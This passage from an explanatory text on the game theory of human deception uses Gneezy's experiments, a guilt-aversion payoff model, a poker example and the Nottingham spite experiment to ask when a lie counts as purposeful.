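$$9-4\alpha>10-10\alpha$$

which is true when α is greater than 1/6. With this payoff, her lie makes her better off, and the spiteful deception has become purposeful.

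The same can be done for honesty. Battigalli and colleagues explain Gneezy's results by adding guilt to the sender's payoff. In their model, she feels guilty if the receiver gets less than she believes he expected:

$$\text{payoff}=\text{her money}-\theta\times\max(0,\ \text{what he expected}-\text{what he gets})$$

Here θ measures how strongly she feels guilt. Suppose she thinks he expects $10 and will probably follow her message.

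- **Treatment 1:** If he chooses B instead of A, she gains $1 and his disappointment rises from 4 to 5. She lies if θ is below 1.
- **Treatment 2:** She still gains $1, but his disappointment rises from 0 to 5. She lies if θ is below 0.2.
- **Treatment 3:** She gains $10, and his disappointment again rises from 0 to 5. She lies if θ is below 2.

If people differ in θ, the fewest will lie in the second treatment and the most in the third, as Gneezy found. Battigalli and colleagues prove that this order holds much more generally, when the sender is unsure what the receiver expects.

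Guilt also explains why some people lie freely in one setting but not in another. The professional poker player Phil Hellmuth once told an opponent between deals that he had held a jack and a ten, when he had really held a ten and a six. He writes that he never lies outside poker. Battigalli and colleagues suggest that he felt no remorse because his opponent expected him to lie and so wasn't disappointed.

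But guilt doesn't explain why people refuse to tell lies that benefit everyone. Battigalli and colleagues accept that many people may also dislike lying as such, which would add another term to the payoff. Ackert, Church and colleagues (2011), in *Lying*, suggest further terms by studying lies that people tell only for psychological rewards, such as preserving their self-image. One could also add amusement for people who enjoy fooling others. With enough of these terms, every deception or honest act benefits the person who chooses it, so calling a deception "purposeful" no longer distinguishes it from any other.

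The usual reply is that payoffs have to be fixed independently of the behaviour they are meant to explain, because a payoff that can be adjusted afterwards to include any motive will fit any behaviour. Fixing them in advance is easy when a designer sets the goal of a robot or a defender. For people, researchers can measure a motive in one task and use it to predict behaviour in another. The Nottingham experiment allows a test of this kind. If B players care only about how many tokens each person gets, the share who lie to get an outcome should match the share who choose it directly. In the 9-token version the shares roughly matched, so spite alone was enough to explain the lies. In the 12-token version they did not match, which is evidence that people were reluctant to lie for profit.

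The guilt explanation passes a weaker version of this test. Battigalli and colleagues chose it after seeing Gneezy's results, but the theory does rule out some results, such as more lying in the second treatment than in the first.

A payoff in a standard Bayesian game also can't depend directly on what anyone believes. Spite fits this rule because A's tokens depend only on the die roll and her guess. But pleasure in having fooled somebody depends on his belief even if he never acts on it, so adding it to the payoff would reward false beliefs directly, as the exaggeration scores for path planning do. Guilt depends on the receiver's expectations, so it needs an extended theory called psychological game theory.

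One can therefore count spite as part of a player's payoff and still distinguish purposeful deception from deception for its own sake. An experiment could test for the difference by fixing the receiver's choice before the sender's message reaches him, and telling the sender that it is fixed. A sender who wanted his money, or wanted him to lose it, would then have no reason to pay to lie. If she paid anyway, it would be because she wanted him to believe something false.
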